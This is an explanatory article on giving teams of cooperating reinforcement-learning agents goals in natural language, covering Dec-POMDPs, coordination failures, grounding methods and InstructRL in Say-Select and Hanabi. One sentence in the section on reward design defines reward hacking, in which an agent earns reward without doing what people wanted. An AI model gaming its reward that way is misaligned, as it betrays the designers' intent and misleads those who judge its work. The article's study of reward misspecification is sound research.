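# Natural-language instructions as goals for teams of cooperating agents

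## What it means to give a team of learning agents a goal in words

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or players in a simulated game, learn by trial and error to increase a shared reward. An engineer normally states the team's goal by writing that reward as a formula. Newer research lets people state goals, rules and preferred strategies in ordinary sentences, and uses pre-trained language models (networks already trained on large amounts of text) to turn those sentences into behaviour. An instruction here is a sentence from a person or another agent about what the team or one of its members should do, avoid or prefer.

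Yano, Shibata and colleagues (2025), in *ICCO*, use a game that contains most of the difficulties. Three robots on a square field 6.5 metres on a side have to carry six scattered resources to their home base and keep an invader out of it. Each robot observes only what lies within 0.65 metres, about 3 percent of the field. Suppose a person says "gather at the centre". A robot with nothing nearby can set off at once, but one that is about to intercept the invader should finish first, and neither can see what is around the other. Yano and colleagues count finishing the interception first as the right way to follow the order.

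### The formal model

Researchers usually model such a problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent chooses its action alone. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) lists nine components of a Dec-POMDP.

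| Symbol | Meaning | In the resource game |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | three robots |
| S | the possible states, with a distribution b₀ over starting states | positions of robots, resources and invader |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; one from each agent makes a joint action **a** | one robot's moves |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that **a** turns state s into s′ | how everything moves, and where new resources appear |
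| R(s, **a**) | the reward for the whole team | +5 for a pick-up, +1 for a delivery, +4 for hitting the invader, −4 if it gets home |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | whatever lies within 0.65 metres |
| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | the probability of the joint observation **o** after **a** has led to s′ | follows from the positions |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 145 in training |
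| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which sets how much later rewards count | below 1 |

Nothing in the table is a sentence, so anyone who wants to instruct the team in words has to add the instruction to the model. *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) does this in the most direct way, by attaching the current instruction c to the state and to every agent's observation, and giving each c its own reward function R_c.

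An agent's policy πᵢ maps its history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, to an action or to probabilities over actions. A joint policy consists of one such policy for each agent. Amato notes that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. For example, a robot that has just lost sight of the invader needs its history to know where it last saw the invader.

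The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, discounted by how late they come: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A value function V(**h**) gives the return that a joint policy can expect after the joint history **h**, and Q(**h**, **a**) gives the return expected from taking the joint action **a** first. These values are recursive, since what a situation is worth now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the situation that follows. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, turns every experience into a target

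y = r + γ · max Q(**h**′, **a**′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions **a**′, and then moves its estimate of Q(**h**, **a**) towards y. This is a Bellman update. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ignore everything except one pick-up. The pick-up is worth 5, the move before it 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the move before that 4.05. Reward spreads backwards through the game in this way. So does the effect of an instruction. If a sentence changes the reward, it changes the estimate of the future inside the target, and through it the value of moves that the agents made before anyone spoke.

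Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees everything can be solved in polynomial time. By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 256 policies over three steps. Three such agents have about 17 million joint policies, and a fourth step raises the number to about 280 trillion.

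Most practical methods use central training with separate execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use any information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history. Some methods learn one value for the whole team and split it among the agents. In QMIX, which Yano and colleagues build on, the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises, so if each robot picks its own best action, together they pick the best joint action by the team's estimate. Other methods train a central critic, a network that estimates the team's value, and use its estimates to update the separate policies. With either approach, an instruction that every robot receives is one of the few things the robots are sure to have in common during execution.

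### Why a team is harder to instruct than one agent

Robots given the same instruction may need to act differently. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that carry objects together, two robots stand face to face across a box. When the team is told to move towards the leader's front, the leader steps forward and its partner steps backward. A fixed table of roles handles that case. For less regular tasks, people often write out each robot's part by hand. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a sentence into movement. In one of its tasks, aligning a camera with a steak, two robots receive a sentence about lifting the camera, and a third receives one about lifting the steak and staying still. Yano and colleagues object that writing separate instructions puts a heavy burden on the instructor.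 It also fixes the division of work in advance, although each robot has to keep adapting to what the others do, as Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language*.

Each agent's narrow view makes this worse. "Everyone to the centre, except whoever is closest to the invader" would be a sensible reading of the order, but no robot in the resource game can tell whether it is the closest. *CHORUS* (2026), which runs one policy separately on each robot of a small team, eases the problem by using demonstrations in which at least one of a robot's cameras always has the relevant teammate in view. This is feasible around a shared workspace, but not for robots that see 3 percent of a field.

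Even with a full view, a team faces a problem that a lone agent does not, because many joint strategies can be equally good but incompatible if agents follow different ones. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) gives a small example in which two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

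| | Partner takes 1 | Partner takes 2 | Partner takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent takes 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent takes 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Both take 1" and "both take 2" are each optimal. Nothing in the game favours either, so chance in the training run decides which one a pair learns. If an agent from a pair that learned 1 plays with an agent from a pair that learned 2, they lose 2 points. Testing an agent with its own training partner is called self-play, and testing it with a separately trained partner is called cross-play. In a large population of optimal pairs, self-play yields 2 and cross-play averages 0. Treating the team as one agent hides this problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this simplification keeps the optimal value but loses the information about which optimum each member will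 pick.

The effect is also large in bigger games. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compare methods on Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen. On one layout, agents trained by plain self-play score 154 with a partner from the same run and −55 with a partner from another run. This drop can be avoided, since Forkel and colleagues prove that enough added randomness in training leads every run to the same joint policy, though sometimes a poor one. Chirra and colleagues also had recent language models write the agents' policies as programs. On the same layout, the programs from GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with a partner from the same run and 137 with a partner from another run.

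Agents can also coordinate by following an instruction in words. In the small game, agents that cannot agree beforehand do best to take action 3 and settle for 1 point. If somebody tells both of them to "take the first action", they get 2. This kind of instruction doesn't reduce the team's reward, because it only picks among strategies that earn equal reward. But in the resource game, "go right" draws the robots away from their work, so following it conflicts with maximizing the task reward.

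### Why words, and what a language model adds

The first reason to state goals in words is that people write reward functions badly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observed that designers make sure a reward works in the training situations they have in mind, but the same reward can lead the agent astray in a new one. They proposed treating a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed researchers about how they had arrived at their reward functions. For all eight publications whose design process was described, the researchers had adjusted the function by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) adds that tasks often have conflicting objectives, and that a badly specified reward invites reward hacking, in which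 the agent earns reward without doing what people wanted.

The resource game has the same weakness. Someone who wants the robots to guard more and collect less must guess new values for the 5, the 1 and the 4, and train again. Saying "guard more" is easier, but training still depends on a reward formula. Yano and colleagues reward their robots for moving along the route that an instruction lays out, and multiply that term by 1.3. Users never see this number, but it helps determine how much following the instruction counts relative to collecting.

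Work on single agents that follow instructions predates current language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) already required such agents to carry out instructions they had not seen in training. Sebastián and colleagues recount that early robot systems matched phrases to program steps one by one, which took a great deal of manual design and failed when the speaker's intent was ambiguous. Pre-trained models remove much of that design work.

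As Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) explains in *Multi-Agent Language Models*, a text encoder such as BERT turns a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed length. Lin and colleagues keep the encoder frozen, meaning that training does not change it, and rely on "get me a tomato" and "please grab a tomato" having much the same effect on the agents. Training must still connect the vector to tomatoes in the game. A language model can also rate actions. Given the instruction and a description of the scene, it yields a probability for each thing the agent might do next. Language models can also write plans or programs. Sebastián and colleagues have a model break tasks into steps before deployment, then use the result to train a small network that runs on the robots themselves. In Chirra and colleagues' study, a model writes programs that then play without any further calls to it.

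### Where an instruction can enter

Lists of the uses of language models in reinforcement learning, such as the one in *LLM-Explorer* (2025), include some that involve no instruction, for example designing the agent's state representation. Five places matter for a sentence that tells a team what to do.

- Policy input: the agent receives the sentence, or its vector, beside its observation, which makes its policy a language-conditioned policy.
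- Reward or constraint: the sentence changes what earns points, as when Lin and colleagues attach a large penalty to breaking the rule "don't use the left cutting board".
- Prior policy: a language model turns the sentence into rough preferences over actions, and training pulls the agents towards them, a method that Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, tested on the card game Hanabi.
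- Subgoals: a language model or another component splits the sentence into intermediate aims and gives them to individual agents.
- Prompt: each agent is itself a language model and reads the sentence directly, so that in *LangMARL* (2026), for instance, the policy consists of text.

Where the instruction enters the system determines when a person can still change it. Hu and Sadigh hold the instruction fixed throughout training, so changing the strategy requires a new training run. An instruction in the policy input can change in the middle of an episode if the agents have trained with such changes. Rewriting a prompt requires no training. Many systems use the instruction in more than one place. Lin and colleagues put it in both the policy input and the reward, because training doesn't teach an agent to follow an instruction that never affects its reward.

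### Understanding, obeying and still doing the job

"The team follows instructions" can mean that the agents register what a sentence means, that they do what it says, or that they do what it says and remain good at their original task. Teams meet some of these standards without meeting all of them more often than one might expect.

Single language-model agents are known to sometimes understand a task but fail to act on that understanding. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model Gemma2 27B had to work out a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, then act on its own figures. Its reasoning was correct 89 percent of the time, but its choices did not reliably follow that reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar in small grid worlds, where information about the state and the value of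 actions was often more reliably present inside the model than reflected in its behaviour. They caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure. Whatever the cause, a correct paraphrase of an order is weak evidence that an agent will carry it out.

Lin and colleagues supply usable measures for the other two meanings. Compliance is the number of instructions the agents follow divided by the number they receive, with instructions arriving at random moments during play. Base task performance is the team's score on its original task when nobody gives any instruction. A team can do well on one and fail on the other, so reporting only one figure can make a failing team look successful. Lin and colleagues first trained agents by adding rewards for obedience. In a box-pushing task, these agents kept a base score of 271, against 290 for agents that had never received an instruction,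 but complied only 5 percent of the time. In a cooking task, they complied 93 percent of the time, but their base score was 3.6, against 152 for agents that had never received an instruction.

Base task performance comes from episodes without instructions, so it does not show how much work the team gets done while following one. Compliance depends on a test that somebody has to write for every instruction, based on an interpretation of what the speaker meant. If a robot is told to "gather at the centre" but stops the invader first and arrives twenty steps after the others, whether it complied depends on the test's time limit.

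## How words are tied to what agents see and do

An agent can follow "gather at the centre" only if something connects "centre" with a region of the field and "gather" with the moves that lead there. Researchers call this link grounding. Pre-training on text provides only part of this grounding, because a model cannot learn from text alone which of a robot's sensor readings correspond to a corner or an invader. Designers get the rest from four main sources.

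| Source of the link | What goes in | What the agents learn | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | instructions, with the actions people took on reading them | which actions follow which words | rare instructions, and actions that the situation already predicts |
| Frozen encoder | one fixed vector per sentence, and a reward for each task | which behaviour earns reward under which vector | encoders that blur differences that matter to the task |
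| Text descriptions | the observation and the possible actions, in words | no grounding, since a programmer writes it | missing details, actions without names, slow decisions |
| Aligned messages | recorded sentences matched to situations | to send vectors that resemble those sentences | situations for which nobody recorded a sentence |

### Copying people who follow instructions

In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019), Hu, Gong and colleagues collected human examples on a large scale using a strategy game based on the earlier MiniRTS. Each side mines resources, constructs buildings and trains an army on a random map of 32 by 32 cells, most of it hidden at first. Spearmen are strong against cavalry, cavalry against swordsmen, and swordsmen against spearmen, so players have to plan around what the enemy is building.

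Pairs of people played against a programmed opponent. The instructor planned the game and typed orders but could not touch the units. The executor moved the units, and their task was to carry out the orders, not to win. The pairs played 5,392 games and won 58.6 percent of them. The games produced 76,045 instructions paired with their executions, with about 14 instructions per game and seven low-level actions per instruction. The instructions included 50,669 different sentences, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

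Hu and colleagues then trained two networks to imitate the two roles. The instructor network uses the current state of the game to predict whether to issue a new instruction and, in the main version, picks one of the 500 most common instructions. The executor network chooses an action for every unit, first its type (such as move, attack or gather) and then its target. The executor computes a separate weighted mix of the last five instructions for each unit, so that an instruction to the cavalry doesn't redirect the peasants. When the executor received only the latest instruction, its win rate fell from 57.9 to 52.9 percent.

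Training involves no reward. For each recorded moment s, which includes the instructions, the executor network minimises

−Σ log P(aᵤ | s)

where aᵤ is what the human executor did with unit u. "Attack" therefore comes to mean whatever people did after reading "attack". Hu and colleagues tested several ways of reading the instruction against a network that copied human actions without any language.

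| How the executor network reads an instruction | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
| Each sentence as one indivisible symbol | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| As a sum of word vectors | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| As words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

Splitting sentences into words helps because agents can use what they learned from every other order about dragons to interpret an unfamiliar one. Word order adds a small further benefit because without it, "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" are the same input.

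These win rates show that language improved play, but not that the executor network follows instructions. Giving the model the instructions made the recorded human actions only about 1.3 times as probable, going by the average log-likelihoods that Hu and colleagues report. The network sometimes acted without an instruction, partly because people had done so and partly, they concluded, because it had failed to learn how actions depend on instructions. The instructor network also made mistakes, such as ordering attacks with units that it didn't have. Collecting the data took pairs of people more than 1,400 hours, at 16 minutes a game, and the data ground words only in this one game. Because a single network moves all the units, the method doesn't deal with teammates who see different things.

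### Learning to use the vectors of a frozen encoder

Agents that use a frozen language encoder don't need to learn English from the game. In *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation*, Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues (2024) used one to steer up to five wheeled robots around a square 3.8 metres on a side. Each robot receives its own command, such as "navigate to the left edge". The encoder, a language model called GTE-Base, processes the command only once, when it arrives, and turns it into 768 numbers. From then on, a small network combines these numbers with the robots' positions and velocities to choose whether the robot moves in one of eight directions or stands still. Each choice takes under 2 milliseconds.

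The training data came from a single robot that drove at random for 90 minutes and logged one movement per second, 5,400 in all. To simulate a team, the program draws five of these movements at random, treats them as five robots moving at the same moment, and assigns each one a different command. This yields about 10¹⁸ possible teams. The method works because a robot's motion depends only on its own action until it bumps into something, and the program can compute collisions from the positions.

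The grounding comes from the reward. Each command belongs to a coordinate, and the program rewards a movement for bringing the robot closer to it and penalises collisions. A second of driving west therefore scores well under "navigate to the left edge" and badly under "navigate to the right edge". The program can score each recorded movement under all 396 training commands, which gives the network 396 examples to learn from.

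Learning from fixed data creates a difficulty for the Q-learning target r + γ · max Q. The maximum favours actions whose value the network overestimates, and a robot that never tries them out never discovers the error. Morad and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average over all nine actions, or with a weighted average that favours the better ones:

y = r + γ · Σ w(a′) Q(s′, a′), where w(a′) is proportional to exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)

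The weighted average becomes the maximum when τ is very small and the plain average when τ is very large. Real robots with policies trained using the maximum drove to the boundary and stayed there whatever the command. With the weighted average, a team of five completed 19 of 20 rounds of familiar commands and 18 of 20 rounds of unseen ones, and a team of three completed 10 of 10 and 9 of 10, respectively. The five robots scraped each other twice in 20 minutes. A round counted as a success when the robots' average distance from their goals fell below 25 centimetres, so a team could succeed even if one robot missed its goal.

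The unseen commands tested new wording more than new goals. According to the project's page, *Commanding multi-robot systems with natural language*, the phrases "go to the" and "north east" never occurred in training. But there are only eight destinations (four edges and four corners), and the north-east corner was already familiar to the robots under other names, such as "top right corner".

How well a sentence vector conveys a location depends on the encoder. Morad and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the goal's coordinates from the sentence vector, then tested it on unseen commands. The average error was 7 centimetres with GTE-Base but nearly a metre with MiniLM, in a test where the edges lay only 1.1 metres from the centre. Some general-purpose encoders evidently produce vectors that are little use for telling corners apart, and training can't fix this because the encoder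 is frozen.

Sentence vectors also have many dimensions compared with a robot's observations. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025), which trains agents in simulated economies, passes each vector through a small layer that reduces it to fewer dimensions and scales it to unit length. Training updates this layer but not the encoder.

The navigation task leaves out the hardest parts of teamwork. Each robot has its own command, receives the observations and commands of all the others, and earns a reward that doesn't depend on a joint result. Morad and colleagues expect that tasks with a team-wide reward would need recordings of real teams. Their approach to such tasks would also allow continuous actions, but then the network that picks actions and the one that estimates their value would both have to handle sentences they weren't trained on.

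### Describing the situation to a language model

A language model can evaluate actions directly if a program first describes the situation in words. In *LangMARL*, the model receives the policy and a description of the observation as text, and its output is the agent's action. Hu and Sadigh's system for Hanabi also relies on descriptions of moves. In such systems, a programmer links words to the environment by hand, writing code that turns coordinates into "the invader is close, on your left" and code that turns the answer "intercept it" into movement.

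The language model cannot take into account anything the description omits. Suppose the description includes the fact that the invader is near but not which way it is heading. The model then receives the same text whether the invader is approaching the base or leaving it, so it gives the same advice. A better language model wouldn't help, because the text would still lack the invader's heading. An exhaustive description avoids this problem but makes every decision slower.

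Continuous actions cause a different loss, because most of them have no name. A model can rate nine named moves, but a wheel speed can take any value in a range. Dividing the speed of each of four wheels into ten levels gives 10,000 combinations to rate and still excludes the speeds between those levels. Designers can instead have the model choose a macro-action, an action lasting several time steps such as "fetch the tomato", and leave the movement to an ordinary controller. An instruction like "carry it gently" then has no effect unless someone has built a gentle version of the action.

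The method works well when text can hold nearly everything that matters. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) wrote a text interface for two games, designed to give language models the same information that agents trained by reinforcement learning receive. In a search-and-rescue game, teams of language-model agents finished in 15.9 steps on average, against 22.0 for trained agents. In a simpler game where predators hunt prey on a grid, the trained agents were faster, with 4.3 steps against 6.8. However, step counts exclude thinking time. Morad and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a compressed Llama 2 model produced fewer than two word-pieces per second on a robot's onboard computer.

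### Giving the agents' own messages a human meaning

Agents that see different things do better if they can exchange messages, and they can learn to do so through reinforcement learning. But agents trained only on the task reward develop a private code. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) proposed an early remedy. One agent had to tell another which of two pictures was the target, and between rounds the sender also practised giving objects their conventional names. The pair still communicated perfectly, and many of their symbols now matched human labels.

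Other researchers tied messages to something besides human words. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) had agents broadcast compressed versions of what they observed, which gives the agents a common language, though not one that people speak. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, by Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), human partners had to learn the agents' symbols, and they learned faster when each symbol stood for a learned prototype.

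Li and colleagues use language models to supply the human side. Their method, LangGround, has three steps:

1. Language-model agents play the game through the text interface. The researchers store each message with the observation and action that went with it.
2. New agents learn the game by reinforcement learning. At each step an agent may send a vector c of 256 numbers, which the training also pulls towards the vector of the message stored for the same observation and action.
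3. To read a message, a program looks up the stored sentence whose vector is closest to c.

The training minimises

L = L_RL + λ · Σ [1 − cos(c, m)]

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and m is the vector of the stored message. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and λ sets how much sounding human counts relative to doing the task. Li and colleagues found no cost to the task. Their agents roughly matched the best earlier methods in the hunting game and finished search and rescue in fewer steps than all of them. One reason they suggest is that the stored messages came from competent players, so they also hint at good actions.

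Li and colleagues also removed four prey locations from training and checked what the agents sent when they met prey there. The vectors remained close to the stored messages, with cosine similarities around 0.8, but a translation could be fluent and still give the wrong location. For prey at (1,1), the example translation was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". On a larger map, the cosine similarity fell from 0.78 with stored messages for all situations to 0.67 with three quarters of them, 0.30 with half and 0.19 with a quarter.

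The test most like instructing a team paired two trained agents with one language-model agent they had not encountered before. The results are the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Team | Hunt, seeing adjacent cells | Hunt, seeing own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents with a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Agents that broadcast compressed observations, with a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
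| Silent agents with a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Messages with a human meaning helped in both hunting games, but in search and rescue the agents with the unreadable code did better. Each figure comes from 24 episodes with large variation. In the first column the standard deviations are about 6 steps, so a lead of 1.8 steps could easily be chance. No people took part, and the language model also stood in for a human partner. The stored messages mostly report what an agent sees or is doing. They could teach a team to understand "prey at (3,1)", but this training doesn't reward an agent for obeying "leave the prey alone".

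Later systems develop the same idea. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to produce and interpret descriptions of their observations, and find that these agents cooperate better with new partners than agents that invent their own code. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, compress messages into discrete symbols and align the symbols with human concepts, again using data from a language model.

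Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues describe a simpler agent, which only has to listen, in a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They had a language model write many phrasings of each message that a partner might send, converted these to sentence vectors, and trained an autoencoder on the vectors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. The half that compresses the input became part of a reinforcement learning agent, which received these few numbers along with its observation.

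In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the agent can't see certain danger zones, and a programmed partner describes where they are. The agent scored −3.36 on average with messages in unseen wording and −7.40 without messages. In a driving game, where the partner announces the side from which a car will merge, the corresponding scores were 18.17 and 13.98. Both games compare the agent with one that receives no messages, so the results don't show that the autoencoder works better than feeding in the full sentence vector. The partner's messages were also always correct. A test with several learning agents in the kitchen game Overcooked was planned but not yet done.

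### Paraphrase and ambiguity

People can phrase one task in many ways and use similar words for different tasks. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies both problems in single agents that learn from recorded data. It compares the meanings of instructions by their consequences. Two instructions l₁ and l₂ differ in meaning if, under a near-optimal policy, the expected gap |Q(s, a, l₁) − Q(s, a, l₂)| is at least some threshold δ, and they mean the same if it is at most δ/2. By this standard, "go to the north-east corner" and "go to the top right corner" mean the same, while "north-east" and "north-west" differ in meaning despite their similar wording.

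In a toy experiment by Xie and colleagues, an agent had to reach one of ten places, and each instruction was a number that stood for one of them. They always provided 1,024 random trajectories but raised the number of instructions from 1 to 512. With fewer than 16 instructions, the agent usually succeeded. Beyond that, its success rate dropped sharply, and doubling the size of the network didn't prevent the drop. At 512 instructions, the agent had, on average, only two trajectories from which to learn each instruction's meaning. Real sentences are easier to learn from than numbers because a good encoder places paraphrases close together, so examples of one help the agent learn the others.

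DAIL changes ordinary Q-learning in two ways. First, it learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. For example, a task that always yields 5 points and one that yields 0 or 10 with equal chance have the same average, but their distributions are easy to tell apart. Second, it trains the vectors of instructions and trajectories to match when they belong together and to differ otherwise. Xie and colleagues prove that the data needed to tell M tasks apart grows with log(M)/δ², or with log(M)/d² when the agent compares distributions that lie a distance d apart. Adding tasks therefore requires relatively little extra data, but halving the difference between two tasks quadruples the data required.

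In BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "open a red door", DAIL succeeded on 81.7 percent of tasks outside its training set, compared with 72.6 percent for the standard method it extends. Either of DAIL's two changes alone gave 75 to 77 percent. The gain was largest for commands that relate two objects, such as putting a box next to a key, where success rose from 27.6 to 49.1 percent. On human-written walking instructions for simulated homes from the ALFRED benchmark, DAIL reached 92.3 percent on the training set but 56.8 percent on the validation set, where the best other method reached 52.0 percent.

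None of these experiments involved a team, where ambiguity can do more damage. A lone robot told to "move to the other side" might go to the far end of the table when the speaker meant the far wall. Two robots carrying the table together can each choose a sensible reading and pull in different directions.

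## Choosing how the team plays

Some instructions change only how the team reaches its goal, not the goal itself. In the small payoff game, "take the first action" picks one of two equally good pairings, and a football coach who asks for short passes still wants to win. Following such an instruction should reduce the team's reward only slightly. This holds in card games, where the harder problem is getting partners, especially human ones, to follow the same convention. In football, how a team plays is much harder to separate from the result.

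### A language model as tie-breaker

Hu and Sadigh first test their method, InstructRL, on a game they designed called Say-Select. Five balls lie on a table, some worth +1 and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. Each turn, she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks up a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1. Most people would take ball 3 on hearing "3", but a code in which "3" means ball 5 earns just as much. Plain Q-learning settles on a different code of this kind in each run.

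InstructRL gives Bob a sentence: "I should select the same number as my partner". At each turn, a program builds a prompt from this sentence, a description of Alice's latest move ("My partner selected 3") and the opening words "So I should select". GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, then scores each possible continuation from "0" to "5", where 0 stands for quitting. A softmax turns the scores s(a) into a prior policy:

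p(a) = exp(β·s(a)) / Σ exp(β·s(b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b, and β sets how sharply the prior favours high scores. Bob still learns Q-values from the game's reward, but now chooses

a = argmax [Q(h, a) + λ log p(a)]

apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The learning target changes in the same way. It becomes r + γ·Q(h′, a′), where a′ is the next action that this rule would choose. The prior therefore affects which action Bob takes and expects to take later, but it never counts as reward.

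The weight λ sets the price of obedience. Hu and Sadigh use 0.25 in Say-Select. Suppose Alice has said "3", and the language model gives a probability of 0.6 to picking ball 3 and 0.1 to quitting. Ball 3 then has a head start of

0.25 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.1) ≈ 0.45

If both actions have the same Q-value, or if quitting is better by 0.3, Bob picks ball 3. If quitting is better by 1, as it is when ball 3 would lose a point, Bob quits. With these probabilities, the instruction breaks ties and overrides small differences in Q-value, but Bob stops following it once doing so would lower expected return by more than about 0.45. As with other hand-set weights between task and instruction, the effect of λ depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the same λ would give the instruction a tenth of the influence. The instruction also has more influence when the language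 model is very confident. Had the model given quitting a probability of 0.001, the head start would have been 1.6, enough to make Bob pick ball 3 even when it would lose a point.

In all ten training runs, the pair reached the intended convention. Alice names a good ball while any remain and then repeats the last number, and Bob quits when he hears the same number twice. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the prompt contains only Alice's latest number, so the pair must have learned this part from the reward rather than from the language model. They learned which number goes with which ball from the prior, probably early in training, when Bob's Q-values are all close together and a small preference from the prior decides his choice. Once Bob tends to take ball 3 when he hears "3", Alice does best to say "3" when ball 3 is good, and from then on the reward reinforces the same code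 as the instruction.

Hu and Sadigh also build a version on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Here the agent maximises its expected return minus a penalty at each step,

λ · KL(π ‖ p) = λ · Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

which is zero when the policy π equals the prior p and grows as the two diverge. The exchange rate is the same. With λ at 0.25, an agent that always takes an action with a prior probability of 0.1 pays 0.58, and one that always takes an action with a prior probability of 0.6 pays 0.13, again a difference of 0.45.

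### Two conventions for Hanabi

In Hanabi, two players build five coloured stacks of cards, each in order from 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The score is the number of cards played correctly, at most 25, but a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Players need hints to learn which cards to play now and which to save, and experienced players often reserve one kind of hint for each purpose. Colour can mean "play this" and rank "keep this", or the other way round, and either convention works if both players follow it.

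Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour version tells the agent to play the cards that its partner points out by colour, and otherwise allows it to give a colour hint. The language model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5, receives the instruction, a sentence about the partner's last move, and a question such as whether to play the card at position A. An action scores 1 if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise. Hu and Sadigh ran all 3,852 questions for each instruction through the model before training and stored the answers, so training makes no calls to the model. The whole project cost about $200 in fees.

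Scores of 0 and 1 deliberately discard the model's exact probabilities. The model receives neither the rules nor most of the table, and its probabilities can differ arbitrarily. For example, after a hint about cards A and C, it gave "yes" a probability of 4 percent for playing card B but less than 0.01 percent for card E, although the hint concerned neither. The coarse scores also limit the instruction's influence. With β at 1, a recommended move has an advantage of exactly λ over one that isn't recommended. In the Q-learning version, λ starts at 0.15 and halves every 50,000 batches of games, which leaves it below 0.01 in the last stage of training. A correctly played card earns 1 point, so the instruction never outweighs a difference of more than 0.15 points.

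The instructions changed how the agents played. Over 1,000 games, plain Q-learning agents used a mixture of colour and rank hints to mark playable cards, whereas the instructed agents strongly favoured the kind named in their instruction. They also relied on those hints when deciding which cards to play. The instructions barely affected scores in self-play. Q-learning agents scored 23.8 with the colour rule and 23.9 with the rank rule, compared with 24.0 without an instruction. PPO agents scored 24.3 with the colour rule, 24.1 with the rank rule and 24.3 without an instruction.

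Agents from separate runs also scored within 0.2 points of their self-play scores when paired, but so did the plain agents, so the instruction explains little of this result. All the agents began from the same policy, which Hu and Sadigh took from off-belief learning, a method designed to stop agents from developing private conventions. This policy plays a card only when the known facts show that it is safe, and it uses both kinds of hint. In Hanabi, then, the instruction mainly determined which convention agents from separate runs shared. Say-Select provides better evidence that instructions can lead separately trained agents to the same convention.

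### What people gained from seeing the instruction

Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the plain Q-learning agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they didn't see, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it, because a lost game scores 0.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average of the games not lost |
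|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from running out of lives less often. In games where that didn't happen, people did about as well with any of the agents. Without the instruction, people more often misread a hint, played the wrong card and ran out of lives.

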